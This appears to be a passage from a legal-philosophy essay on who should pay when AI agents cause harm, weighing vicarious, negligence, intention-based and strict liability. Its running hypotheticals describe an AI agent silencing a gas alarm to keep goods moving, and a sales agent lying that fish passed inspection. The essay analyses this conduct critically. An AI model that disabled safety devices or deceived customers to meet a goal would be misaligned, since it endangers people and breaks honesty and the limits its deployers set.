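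Huberman defends this shortcut with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. You use physics to predict what a dropped stone will do, and you predict what an alarm clock will do by assuming that it works as its designer intended. To beat a chess computer, you assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, because calculating its next move from its code would be hopeless. Dennett calls this last approach the intentional stance. Huberman thinks courts should adopt it towards autonomous machines for the same practical reason. He takes no position on whether machines have minds, and he acknowledges that the approach is a legal fiction.

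The second requirement is a relationship like employment. The warehouse agent could not have signed a contract. Human agents, such as lawyers and company directors, also owe their clients or companies a duty of loyalty, which a machine cannot owe. Huberman replies that the law needs consent and loyalty only because human agents have lives and interests of their own. A machine has no interests that could conflict with its user's, so it can be what he calls a pure legal agent, whose acts have legal consequences for someone else and none for itself.

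Huberman says machines act "exclusively" for their deployers' purposes, but his argument requires only that the agent was acting for nobody else. The word sounds odd applied to misaligned systems, since an agent that faithfully pursued what the distributor wanted would have left the alarm on. Still, the agent silenced the alarm to keep the distributor's goods moving, and that was the distributor's purpose even though the agent served it badly.

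For the third requirement, Huberman asks whether the harm came from a risk characteristic of the machine's task. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian has made a driving error, so whoever deployed it should pay. If a car starts its engine in a closed garage to recharge its battery and kills a passenger with carbon monoxide, the harm may fall outside the risks characteristic of its task. The warehouse agent's behaviour falls well within them, because an agent whose job is to keep goods moving is likely to meet devices that stop them.

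If a court accepted all this, the driver would win in both versions of the accident. No reasonable manager would have turned off a gas alarm and left it off for days, and the number of tests the developer had run would make no difference.

The weak point of this approach is its fiction that the system's conduct is the developer's. When a night manager silences the alarm, a person breaches a duty to the driver, and the court then decides who else must answer for that wrong. When the AI agent silences it, nobody has breached a duty that the court could attribute to anyone else. Huberman answers that the machine has no legal standing, so its acts belong entirely to its principal, and Weinrib's picture of a single actor therefore fits machines better than employees. The principal also has no employee from whom to reclaim the damages, which removes the main objection to that picture.

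On this understanding, the breach must be the company's own, so the company must owe the people around it careful conduct by whatever it puts to work, as well as its own care. The law already recognises some duties of this kind. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a school authority could be liable if an independent contractor had been negligent during a pupil's swimming lesson, because the authority had a duty to see that care was taken, not merely to choose a good contractor. But that duty depended on the pupil being in the school's charge, and courts have been reluctant to impose it in favour of strangers. Extending it to every user of an AI agent would need more justification than the comparison with employees provides by itself.

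### Developer or deployer

Vicarious liability also might not reach the developer. Huberman uses "deployer" for whichever company the law chooses to treat as the machine's principal, and he leaves open whether that is a user or a company that makes and sells the machine. The comparison with employment suggests the user. The food distributor gave the agent its task and benefited from its work, much as it would have with a night manager, whereas the developer had no interest in whether a particular pallet left on time. Schneier (2026) likewise argues in *AI and Liability* that AI agents are agents of the person or organisation that deploys them.

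Huberman argues that the maker should be liable because the machine's dispositions come from the people who designed it. He adds that this would be a smaller change in the law, since makers are already liable for defective products. In the warehouse, the distributor could tell the agent what to ship but had no say in how it dealt with interruptions.

*Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946) suggests a way to choose. A harbour board had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The House of Lords held the board liable rather than the stevedores, because the stevedores could tell the driver which cargo to lift but not how to work the crane. If the warehouse agent runs on the developer's servers, and the developer can monitor it, update it and shut it down, the developer's position resembles the board's. If the distributor has downloaded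 the model and runs it on its own computers, the developer looks more like a manufacturer that sold a crane.

Huberman would decide which company is liable by considering who can bear the costs most efficiently, how liability would affect innovation, and whether victims could get paid, as well as what each party owes to others. Social policy fits awkwardly here, because he set out to show that liability for machines reflects one party's special responsibility for a loss. If the choice of defendant depends partly on which company has better insurance, his account does not fully explain why the developer in particular should be liable, which is what the developer would most want explained. A test based on control, like the one in the crane case, would settle the question by looking only at the parties themselves.

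### Where the comparison with employees breaks down

Ramakrishnan objects to vicarious liability for AI developers even when it is clear who the principal is. Suppose someone asks an agent to buy party supplies online, and the agent starts a conversation with a stranger and defrauds them. Since the fraud has nothing to do with the shopping, he thinks treating it as part of the agent's task would strain the doctrine.

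Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, earlier raised a more general form of this worry, using the example of HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of its spaceship's crew. Vladeck argues that an agent who defies his principal's instructions and goes off on a frolic is no longer an agent in any ordinary legal sense, and that HAL had become an agent of no one. If this were right, the worst behaviour would be the hardest to attribute to anybody.

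As Huberman argues, the *Bushey* and *Bazley* decisions are a good answer to Vladeck. The charity in *Bazley* had not authorised the abuse, which defeated the whole purpose of its work, but it was still liable. The party-supplies fraud is a harder case. Ramakrishnan relies on an influential American statement of agency law, under which an employee's independent course of conduct falls outside the job if it is not meant to serve the employer at all. A Canadian court might instead ask whether sending an agent onto the internet to deal with strangers significantly increased the risk that it would cheat one of them. The answer could easily be yes, so the strength of this objection depends on where the victim sues.

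A developer may also have given up control of its model long before the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to use, without training it to avoid harmful answers. A user downloads the model and asks it a question, and it falsely describes an innocent person as a convicted arsonist. Ramakrishnan thinks it plausible that this person should have a claim against the developer, but not because the model was acting for the developer. He compares the developer to a charity that gives job training to a wayward young man, who is not the charity's agent if he later commits a tort while working for someone else. Here the objection seems correct, and the crane case supports it, but the developer could still be liable for its own carelessness in publishing the model.

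For Ramakrishnan, these cases show that courts would be asking the wrong question. In his clearest example, a user asks a chatbot whether a mushroom is edible, is told that it is, and falls ill. If the model made up the answer, a court might call the model negligent. If the model took the answer from a reference database the developer had attached, the court would have to consider whether the model was reasonable to trust the database. Ramakrishnan finds it absurd that the developer's liability should depend on this, because he thinks what matters is whether the developer took care over the information it supplied. This is a reason not to replace negligence with vicarious liability, but a weaker reason not to have both, as courts do with employers, who can be liable for their own carelessness as well as their employees'.

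### Judging a system by its record

Ramakrishnan's most serious objection concerns what it would mean for a model to be negligent. Sometimes a model visibly weighs a risk and gets it wrong, and a court could judge that as it would judge a person's reasoning. But a model that looks at a scan and names a disease may do so without any reasoning that anyone can follow. Even a careful doctor can misread a scan, so a wrong answer alone does not show that there was a tort.

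Some writers, including the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis in *Reasonable AI* (2025), propose judging a system's negligence statistically. As Ramakrishnan describes the approach, a system counts as negligent if it performs worse than a suitable baseline. A court might compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors doing the same work, or a self-driving car's crash rate with that of ordinary cars.

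The warehouse example shows how such a standard would work. Suppose that competent night managers wrongly disable an alarm once in every 5,000 times it trips, and that in the careful case the agent does so once in 10,000. Across the developer's 2,000 warehouses, managers would have wrongly disabled about 21 alarms a year, compared with the agent's ten. The agent is safer than the people it replaced, so it is not negligent and the driver recovers nothing. In the careless case, the agent wrongly disables one alarm in 500, or about 208 a year. That is ten times the managers' rate, so the agent is negligent and the driver recovers damages.

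These results are much the same as those of an ordinary negligence claim against the developer. That may reassure developers, but it means the statistical standard gives the driver in the careful case no more than they already had. The standard does make the claim easier to prove, since the driver would need the agent's record and not the developer's testing files.

The standard also judges machines differently from people. A surgeon who carelessly leaves a swab inside a patient is liable to that patient, even with the best record in the hospital. The night manager could not avoid liability by showing that other managers silence alarms more often. A defender of the standard could answer that a court can investigate what a person did on the day and distinguish a careless slip from an honest misjudgment, while a model's overall record may be the only evidence of how careful it is. This argument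 is good for scans, where competent people often disagree, but weak for an agent that turned off a gas alarm and left it off, because anyone can see that this was wrong without knowing how often it happens.

Ramakrishnan raises two further problems with the baseline. First, it may disappear. If nearly all competent doctors come to use the same diagnostic model, the profession's error rate will be the model's own, so the model can never do worse than the baseline. Second, general-purpose systems often do things that have no obvious comparison. He imagines a household assistant, far more capable than Amazon's Alexa, that malfunctions and burns the house down. No human job matches the assistant's, and he sees no principled way to decide whether a court should compare it only with assistants built on the same kind of model, only with those that have the same computing power, or with anything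 that does similar work.

Much of this difficulty does not arise for the warehouse agent because it took over a recognisable job. The objection grows stronger the less a system's work resembles work that people used to do, and those are also the cases in which a court would most need the standard.

### Wrongs that require an intention

So far the agent has behaved carelessly by human standards. Fraud is different because it depends on a state of mind. Suppose the distributor also lets the agent sell surplus stock, with instructions to keep the business profitable. The agent tells a restaurant owner that a shipment of frozen fish has passed a safety inspection. There was no inspection, the fish is unfit to eat, and the owner loses $40,000. The owner could sue the distributor for breach of contract, but the distributor has gone bankrupt, so the owner seeks compensation from the developer.

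If a human salesperson had lied like this, the employer would be liable for the fraud, even if it knew nothing of the lie. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a clerk at a law firm tricked a widow into signing her property over to him. The House of Lords held the firm liable, although it was innocent and gained nothing. But a fraud claim requires that someone knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and nobody at the distributor or the developer knew that the agent had said anything about an inspection. It is also unclear whether the agent can know or care about anything.

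Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the view that current AI systems do not have intentions as people do. If liability depended on intention, companies could escape it by using AI in place of people. They propose that courts presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where the law would require knowledge, recklessness or purpose from a person, they would ask whether those who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably.

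Their justification starts from why the law considers states of mind. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In *Counterman v Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man accused of making threats had some awareness of how his words would come across. Such rules protect people who might otherwise keep silent for fear of making an innocent mistake. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear, so the law has no reason to give it the same allowance.

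This is persuasive about fraud, because nobody needs extra freedom to tell customers that uninspected fish is safe. It is less persuasive about speech on public affairs, because a company that fears having to pay for its program's mistakes might train the program to say nothing about politicians, even though the program itself feels no fear. Ayres and Balkin consider the public's interest in receiving information, but they do not think it would justify applying a subjective test to programs.

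Their two proposals can also lead to different results. If the court presumes that the agent intended the restaurant owner to rely on the false statement, and treats the agent as acting for a company, that company is liable however careful it was, but a careful company is not liable if the court asks only whether it behaved reasonably. Ayres and Balkin also hold that, in general, replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce anyone's duty of care. The reasonableness test violates that principle in the fish case, since an employer whose salesperson lied would be liable even if the employer had acted reasonably. To keep the principle, a court would have to presume intention.

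Ramakrishnan thinks less needs to be presumed. He argues that a system can have an intention in the relevant sense if it can pursue ends in the service of its goals, whether or not it is conscious. An AI agent that hires a hitman would be a straightforward example. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also define intention by its function. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they argue that courts have never been able to look inside anyone's mind, so they infer intention from conduct, and that courts attribute intention even to companies, which have no minds.

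This view separates lies from mistakes, a distinction courts would need anyway. If the agent's records show that it checked for an inspection certificate, found none, and claimed there was one because the owner had refused to buy without it, the claim looks like a lie. If it instead described every consignment as inspected because the sales material it learned from usually did, the claim looks like a mistake, and the owner would have to plead carelessness.

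But an intention of this kind is not enough for a wrong. A dog that takes a sausage from a butcher means to get the sausage, but it does not wrong the butcher, because a dog owes nobody a duty. The agent owes nobody a duty either. Finding an intention in the agent therefore establishes the mental element of fraud but does not identify a wrongdoer, so the restaurant owner still needs a way to connect the lie to the developer.

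Negligence is the obvious basis for holding a developer liable, but courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the parties had a contract or some other special relationship. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly certified a company's misleading balance sheet, and a lender who relied on it lost its money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim. Ramakrishnan imagines a stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and makes plausible remarks about the market. Anyone who invests on the parrot's advice has no claim against the trader. He thinks hardly anyone would say the same of a company that carelessly released a lying sales agent, but the usual rule treats the two cases alike.

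He would widen the developer's own duty by having courts require reasonable care not to release agents whose conduct would be an intentional tort or crime if a person did it. He rejects a general duty to prevent fraud by others as too broad, because a programming teacher could then be sued whenever a former student used what they had learned to cheat somebody. He argues that a developer is much closer to its agent's conduct, since it made both the agent and its tendency to deceive. The nearest precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let the victim of a banker's fraud sue the bank for careless supervision. The bank allegedly should have known from the man's past behaviour that he might commit fraud.

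Ramakrishnan also argues that many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and should not now deny any responsibility for it. This argument is weaker because the restaurant owner probably never heard of those promises, and Ramakrishnan acknowledges that it would stretch the usual rule, which protects people who relied on what they were told.

The wider duty's advantage for a corrective justice theorist is that it needs no fiction. The developer breaks a duty that it owes to the people its agent will deal with, and the restaurant owner suffers the loss that the duty was meant to prevent. But the duty requires only reasonable care. If the developer had tested thoroughly for deception and found none, the restaurant owner would be in the same position as the driver in the careful case.

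### Google's own words

A German court has taken a more direct approach, treating an AI system's output as the company's own statement. LG München I (2026), decided by a Munich regional court on 28 May, concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays with its search results. In January, someone searched for a Munich publishing business together with the German word for a scam, a combination that Google's own software suggested. The overview linked the business to unconnected companies and accused it of luring customers into subscriptions they did not know they were buying. The publisher and its subsidiary asked for an injunction.

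Google relied on earlier decisions under which a search engine is responsible for other people's content only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation, but the court refused to apply them. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the judges reasoned that the overview was written in its own words under its own headings, and that some of its claims appeared in none of the sources it cited. The victims could not have sued the writers of the sources over claims they had never made, so they would have had no adequate remedy if Google were not responsible either. Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms, so it had to answer for what the system produced.

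The judges did not need to decide whether the system was an agent or had intended anything. German law strongly protects opinions, but the court gave this one less weight because it came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. This is close to Ayres and Balkin's argument that rules protecting human speakers serve less purpose when the speaker is a program.

Google had also argued that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the overview made sense by itself and gave readers no reason to doubt it. In *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, Connor (2026) reports that a Google spokesperson later said the company invests heavily to ensure that the vast majority of overviews are accurate. Overall accuracy would be relevant under a statistical standard, but the court judged the particular statements about the publishers.

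The decision is weaker support for treating the warehouse agent's conduct as the developer's than it may appear. Google both built and deployed the system, so the court did not have to choose between a developer and a deployer. Google has said it will appeal. The publishers also sought an order to stop the statements rather than compensation, and German law does not require fault for such an order, though it ordinarily does for damages. Even the German rule on employers lets a company escape liability for an employee's tort by proving that it took care in choosing and supervising the employee. If the publishers sued for lost sales, they would probably have to show that Google had been careless, and Google could produce its test results, as the developer would in the careful case.

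## Liability when nobody was careless

In the careful case, the developer ran every known test, and its agent did better than the night managers it replaced. Suppose a court also thinks the remaining risk was small enough for a reasonable company to accept, and refuses to treat the agent's conduct as the developer's own. The driver then has no claim based on anyone's carelessness and is left with strict liability.

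Economists can easily explain why courts impose strict liability on people who blast rock, since a business that must pay for the harm it does will count that harm among its costs. Defenders of corrective justice must either find a wrong in careful conduct or concede that strict liability serves some other purpose. The law professor Cristina Tilley complains in *Just Strict Liability* (2022) that most of them have abandoned the subject to economists.

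### Large risks and one-sided risks

Weinrib thinks that a general rule of strict liability would be as unequal as the lenient standard that Menlove asked for, because it would treat even sensible conduct as a wrong whenever it hurt someone. He therefore has to explain why courts ever impose strict liability. In a passage that *The Failure of Universal Theories of Tort Law* quotes, he argues that the apparent examples are either "extensions of fault liability" or ways of regulating the use of property. He puts blasting in the first group because even a careful blaster exposes the neighbours to far more danger than ordinary life does, and he thinks that excess is enough like carelessness to count as a wrong.

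Weinrib's extension of fault gives the driver very little help. The chance of an injury at any one warehouse is about one in 10,000 a year, and a driver who visits occasionally bears only a fraction of that risk. If the risk had been as great as a blaster's, releasing the agent would probably have been careless anyway. The extension covers cases close to carelessness, but not those in which the developer was careful.

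Ramakrishnan (2026), in *What Is a Tort?*, doubts that the extension works even for blasting. He argues that someone who imposes an unusually large risk for a good enough reason does not treat anyone wrongfully in a sense most people would recognise. Negligence law also lets people impose large risks when it is reasonable. Weinrib relies on Lord Reid's remark about cricket grounds, but Ramakrishnan points out that five years later Lord Reid told courts to weigh a risk against the difficulty and expense of avoiding it.

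George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) bases a victim's claim on a comparison of the risks that the two parties impose on each other. Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so neither should have to pay for a collision unless one of them flew badly. The people in the houses below do nothing to endanger the pilots, so if a plane falls on them, they should be compensated however well the pilot flew. Fletcher's principle is that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk. Victims can therefore claim for harm from a risk greater in degree and different in kind from those they impose on the defendant, whether or not the risk was worth taking for society.

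Fletcher used this principle to explain two well-known decisions. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a landowner's new reservoir burst into old mine workings and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The landowner had to pay even though only his contractors had been careless. Fletcher thought the result would have been different in textile country, where reservoirs were common. In *Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a captain kept his ship tied to a dock through a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that putting to sea would have been foolish but still made the ship's owner pay. The dock posed no comparable danger to the ship.

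The driver is in much the same position as the people under the flight path. A visiting driver may endanger the developer's staff on the road, but doesn't send software into their workplaces to operate the safety equipment. Even if most companies used such agents, the risk would be mutual only among the companies. The difficulty is the size of the risk, because Fletcher requires the risks to differ in degree as well as kind. He admitted that deciding when a risk is excessive takes judgment, and Tilley objects that he never said how large the difference has to be.

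Fletcher's theory may also excuse the developer, because it excuses people who could not have known of the danger, even under strict liability. He cites courts that excused owners of vicious dogs who had no reason to think their dogs dangerous. In a Utah case, blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young, and the court rejected the farmer's claim because nobody could have anticipated it. A developer whose agent never touched a safety device in 3,000 simulated runs was testing for a danger it knew about, so it is more like a blaster who doesn't know which rock will fly than like the dog owners. Where the excuse applies, Fletcher thinks that victims keep their right to compensation but can't enforce it against the person who hurt them, and that they might deserve priority in a social insurance scheme.

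In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Adam Slavny argues that this comparison of risks has no convincing moral basis. He gives more weight to how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the risky activity. The driver could have done nothing about a silent alarm, and the careful developer could have avoided the risk only by withholding the agent. The benefits went to the developer, the distributor and, through lower prices, many other people, perhaps including the driver. These considerations give the driver a good case for compensation, but it is less clear that the developer in particular should pay it.

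American courts use a test that partly resembles Fletcher's theory. They impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities after considering how likely and serious the harm is, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its value outweighs its dangers. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that some uses of AI qualify because the makers admit they do not fully know what their systems can do. She would drop the questions about how common an activity is and whether it suits the place. Even then, the warehouse agent would probably not count as abnormally dangerous, because although care cannot eliminate the risk, the risk is small and the agent is useful.

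### Answering for what one causes

The law professor Richard Epstein has argued since 1973 that when one stranger injures another, the law should ignore how careful the defendant was. In *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), he describes strict liability as an output rule, under which a court starts with the harm, traces it back to somebody's action, and makes that person pay. Negligence is an input rule, because a court must examine the precautions each party did or did not take. Epstein thinks the output rule is simpler and can apply to self-driving cars unchanged. In his view, a new technology gives regulators reason to reconsider what to license, but gives courts no reason to change who pays for past injuries.

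For Epstein, the developer's 3,000 clean runs would be irrelevant in a claim by a stranger. The driver would still have to show that the developer caused the injury, which is difficult without a standard of care to help. The ammonia came from the distributor's pipe, and the agent only removed a protection against it. Epstein's 1973 article counts creating a dangerous condition as a way of causing harm, alongside more direct ways such as hitting someone, and a cold store with an alarm that doesn't work is a dangerous condition. But the distributor owned the cold store and put the agent in charge of it. For self-driving cars, Epstein proposes that every vehicle carry an identifier naming one party, able to pay, who is liable to outsiders for the harm the vehicle does and can then try to recover the money from others in the supply chain. In the warehouse case, that party would more naturally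 be the distributor than the developer.

In 1988 the philosopher Stephen Perry raised a deeper problem, that nearly every accident results from what both parties did. The driver would not have breathed the gas without walking through the door. We say that the gas injured the driver, not that the driver's arrival caused the injury, because we already think that a visitor is entitled to walk in safely. If that is right, causation can't decide who should pay until we know what people were entitled to do. Epstein, in *Toward a General Theory of Tort Law*, replies that strict liability based on a rigorous idea of causation is logically possible and workable. His reply is most convincing when one person hits another. Perry's objection is much stronger for the warehouse accident, in which a leak, a silent alarm and a visitor had to coincide.

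Tony Honoré, Hart's co-author on causation, defended a less demanding idea called outcome responsibility. As a *Book Review* of his collected essays explains, he held that intervening in the world is enough to make us responsible for what follows. In a 1988 essay, he compared acting to placing a bet. He argued that people take credit when their ventures turn out well, even when luck had a lot to do with it, so it is fair that they also take the loss when things turn out badly. He added that anyone with an ordinary capacity to make choices will come out ahead over a lifetime.

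This argument applies unusually well to AI developers, because training produces useful surprises as well as dangerous ones. If the warehouse agent had found a way to save a spoiling shipment that nobody had taught it, the developer would have advertised this, and nobody would have thought that dishonest. It is then hard for the developer to deny any connection to the agent's decision about the alarm. The driver, however, took no part in the developer's bet and won nothing from it, so the promise that luck evens out over a lifetime is no comfort to someone in that position.

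Honoré did not think outcome responsibility always requires compensation. Before it orders compensation, the law also requires either fault or conduct that carries a special risk of harm. Tilley observes that Honoré gave no way to tell a special risk from an ordinary one. Honoré's argument gives a good reason to treat the alarm as the developer's responsibility, but whether the developer has to pay still depends on the size of the risk.

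Gardner's distinction between a duty to try and a duty to succeed gives a firmer account of the driver's case. *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts* (Gardner 2001) begins with the legal theorist Alan Brudner's objection that a strict duty not to injure people would apparently leave us with no right to do anything, since any action might injure somebody. One can answer that such a duty forbids only the actions that do injure someone. We often can't know beforehand which ones those will be, but we often can't know beforehand whether we will keep a promise either. A courier who promises delivery by noon breaks the promise if a bridge collapses on the way, and nobody concludes that couriers have no right to make promises.

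Gardner also argues in *Strict Liability in Private Law* that blameless conduct can have unwelcome moral consequences for the person who acted. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of him if he felt no worse about it than a bystander did. The careful developer may similarly owe the injured driver an explanation, and perhaps an apology, that a rival company does not owe. But it owes the $2 million as repair only if it had a duty to succeed in keeping its agent from disabling safety devices.

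Courts have not clearly recognised a duty of that kind, but a legislature could create one. Gardner thought strict liability defensible when people have fair warning that it applies to an activity they are entering. If a statute required developers to pay whenever an agent disables a safety device and someone gets hurt, a developer that released an agent anyway would accept the duty. Paying the driver would then repair a breach of a duty owed to the driver, even though no one was careless. But corrective justice would not explain why the duty should exist, so legislators would need other reasons for requiring developers, and not surgeons or bus drivers, to guarantee success.

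### Profit and delegation

Gregory Keating, an American law professor, offers one such reason. In Tilley's summary, he distinguishes between wrongful conduct and a wrong that arises only if the injurer refuses to pay. It can be reasonable to do something that will hurt people, but unreasonable to keep the benefits while they bear the losses. The captain in the *Vincent* case did nothing wrong by staying at the dock, but he would have done wrong if he had then left the dock's owner to pay for the damage.

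The sums make strict liability attractive. If the agent injures one person every five years and each injury costs $2 million, the average cost is $400,000 a year, or $200 for each of the 2,000 warehouses. The developer could add that to its price and lose few customers. Without strict liability, one injured driver bears the whole $2 million, and each warehouse gets the agent for $200 a year less than its full cost.

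But the comparison with *Vincent* is imperfect. Staying tied to the dock saved the ship and damaged the dock, so the shipowner's gain and the dock owner's loss came from the same event. The developer gained nothing when its agent silenced the alarm. It profited from selling agents in general, and the driver's injury was an unwanted by-product. Keating's principle must therefore be about sharing the benefits and burdens of a risky activity fairly, which Aristotle called distributive justice. This is still an argument from fairness and does not depend on preventing accidents. But a fund paid for by everyone who profits from warehouse agents, including the distributor, would satisfy the principle as well as a payment from the developer to the driver.

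Tilley tries to find a wrong in careful conduct itself. She argues that tort law expects people to look after one another in a specifically human way, by noticing who is around them, using experience to guess what those people are likely to do, and adjusting their own behaviour before anyone gets hurt. Somebody who hands a task to dynamite or an algorithm gives up the ability to do this. Even if the substitute is cheap, useful and rarely harmful, Tilley thinks that whoever uses it treats the people it affects as unworthy of real human care. She regards this as the wrong that strict liability redresses.

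Under Tilley's theory, a court should apply negligence when a driver-assistance system helps a person who stays in control, because that person can still take care, and strict liability when the car drives itself. The warehouse agent likewise replaced a person, a night manager who would have known without any training data that visitors come through the loading doors. Tilley would therefore let the driver in the warehouse case recover in both the careful and the careless versions, and would see the payment as repair for a wrong. No other theory discussed here gives the driver so direct a claim in the careful version.

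However, this is mainly a claim against someone other than the developer. Tilley writes of drivers, publishers and police who use machines in place of their own judgment. In the warehouse, the distributor did this. The developer made and supplied the replacement, like a manufacturer that sells dynamite to a quarry. Tilley's idea of renouncing care fits best where someone had a relationship with the victim to look after, though the developer arguably joined in the wrong by selling an agent for exactly this purpose.

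The gas alarm is a harder case. It too is a machine doing a job that a watchman could have done, and it cannot notice or understand anyone. If delegating care to such a device is a wrong, the distributor wronged its visitors by installing the alarm. Most people would say instead that the distributor wronged them by letting the alarm go silent. Tilley can reply that communities come to accept some delegations, but then the wrong lies in using a machine that people have not yet accepted, and the idea of human care explains less of why the delegation is wrong.

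AI has also changed since Tilley wrote in 2022. She contrasts people, who can read a situation and adapt, with machines that cannot. Recent agents can often recognise from a delivery schedule that visitors are due and change their plans. If the wrong is using something that can't perceive or adapt, it will shrink as agents improve. If the wrong is withholding human attention, it will remain even when the machine protects people better than any manager could, but it is unclear why the driver should then feel wronged.

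### A system safer than the people it replaced

In *The Reasonable Computer*, the law professor Ryan Abbott says he thinks suppliers are probably already strictly liable for harm done by their autonomous systems, and that this discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. If a supplier can show that its system is safer than a reasonable person, he would hold the supplier liable only when the system's act would be negligent if a person had done it. Eventually, he would judge people by the standard of the computer. A night manager who silenced an alarm that an AI agent would have left on could then be found negligent.

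Abbott's proposal rests on fairness as well as its effect on accidents, because it seems perverse to excuse a clumsy person and hold a more careful machine liable. But in the warehouse, strict liability would be no harsher than the rule for people. A manager who silences a gas alarm and leaves it off is careless, so the employer already has to pay when somebody gets hurt. Managers wrongly disable alarms about twice as often as the agent. Across 2,000 warehouses, their mistakes would cost employers about $800,000 a year, compared with $400,000 for the agent's, so the agent would still be cheaper even if its developer paid for every injury.

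Abbott's objection is much stronger where careful people also make mistakes. A hospital does not have to pay when a competent radiologist, using proper care, misses a tumour that was hard to see. If the developer of a diagnostic system had to pay for every tumour the system missed, the developer would bear costs that hospitals have never borne for their doctors, even if the system missed half as many. Anyone defending strict liability on grounds of justice would have to explain to the radiologist's patient why only the machine's patient gets compensation.

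The English law professors Soyer and Tettenborn (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, start from the opposite worry, that a mistake might lead to liability when a person makes it but not when a computer does. They would impose strict liability when AI causes death or personal injury but require fault when it damages someone's reputation, because they think liability should depend more on how important the victim's loss is than on how risky the system is in the abstract. The injured driver would recover even if nobody was careless. The restaurant owner who bought uninspected fish lost only money, and they would leave the existing law on such losses as it is.

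Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes any general rule of strict liability for AI, partly because an AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks. He also argues that no current theory of tort can justify one system for people and another for machines. The radiologist example supports him. Keating's and Fletcher's reasons for strict liability would apply to a one-sided or profitable risk whether or not it involved AI. Only Tilley's reason is specific to machines, though it also covers dynamite.

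### Whether payment without fault can be repair

In a 2020 article, Huberman objects that relaxing the fault requirement to help victims of autonomous machines removes the reason this particular defendant should pay this particular plaintiff. A court might still have one reason to compensate the plaintiff and another to charge the developer, but the payment would then resemble a tax on the developer and a benefit for the plaintiff.

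This objection damages some theories more than others. Honoré's bet concerns only the developer, which would have received the credit for a success whether or not the driver existed. Keating's argument connects the developer to everyone its agents endanger, but only loosely to this driver. Fletcher can answer Huberman better, because a one-sided risk is by definition imposed by one party on another. Gardner can too, if the duty to succeed is owed to the people near the agent. But a careful developer could deny both that the risk was large, as Fletcher's answer requires, and that anybody created the duty, as Gardner's requires.

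Ramakrishnan thinks the connection does not require a wrong. He opens *What is a Tort?* with a version of his argument that uses an example from the philosopher Judith Thomson. A woman flips a light switch at home, and a freak current that nobody could have foreseen electrocutes someone. She has infringed the victim's right not to be injured but has not mistreated anyone. Ramakrishnan believes that tort law makes people pay when they are morally responsible for infringing a right, and that mistreatment is only the most familiar way of becoming responsible. Someone who decides to impose a substantial, one-sided risk on other people can become responsible without doing anything wrong. On this view, the gap argument's first premise, that one person owes another repair only for a wrong, is false, and the driver can say so without the deterrence account.

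Yet Ramakrishnan warns that people's moral judgments about paying without fault may contradict each other. He imagines a motorist who can escape a threat to her life only by turning her car towards a pedestrian. If she is nearly certain to hit him, the law makes her pay for his injuries, even though she was entitled to save herself. If the chance is only five percent and she hits him, she owes nothing. He can find no plausible and consistent set of principles that supports both results. A consistent rule would make people pay for either most of the harm they cause or almost none of it, and hardly anybody accepts either. He suspects that the law avoids the problem only by putting the two situations in separate legal categories.

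The careful developer poses a risk far below five percent to any particular visitor, but knows it has about an 86 percent chance of injuring somebody within ten years. Courts usually refuse to treat this kind of statistical knowledge as an intention to injure, since otherwise every large builder would commit battery. But people who disagree about the careful case may be focusing on different probabilities.

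### Defective products

Philosophers still disagree, but courts already impose strict liability, most importantly for defective products. Even an injured bystander who never dealt with the manufacturer can sue. American law is strictest about items that leave the factory flawed. If one soft-drink bottle in a million explodes and injures someone, its maker has to pay, however good its inspections were. The law is more lenient about products that are dangerous by design. In many states, the plaintiff must show that the maker could reasonably have adopted a safer design, which comes close to proving carelessness. Other states let plaintiffs win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, as the Raine family argues about ChatGPT.

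The warehouse agent does not fit neatly into either group. Every copy has the same weights, so no copy has a flaw that the others lack, and the problem looks like one of design. But nobody designed the agent to silence alarms, and its behaviour departed from what the developer wanted, just as an exploding bottle departs from what its maker wanted. When the developer was careful, the classification affects whether the driver recovers. If the agent is like the bottle, the driver recovers. If its tendency is a feature of the design, and no reasonable developer could have made it safer, the driver recovers only in a state where courts judge a design by what consumers expect.

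All this assumes that the agent is a product and not a service. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot could be a product. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with characters on the app Character.AI, and she sued the company for strict product liability, among other things. When the company asked the judge to dismiss the case, the judge let the product claims proceed only where they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not the ideas expressed in the conversations.

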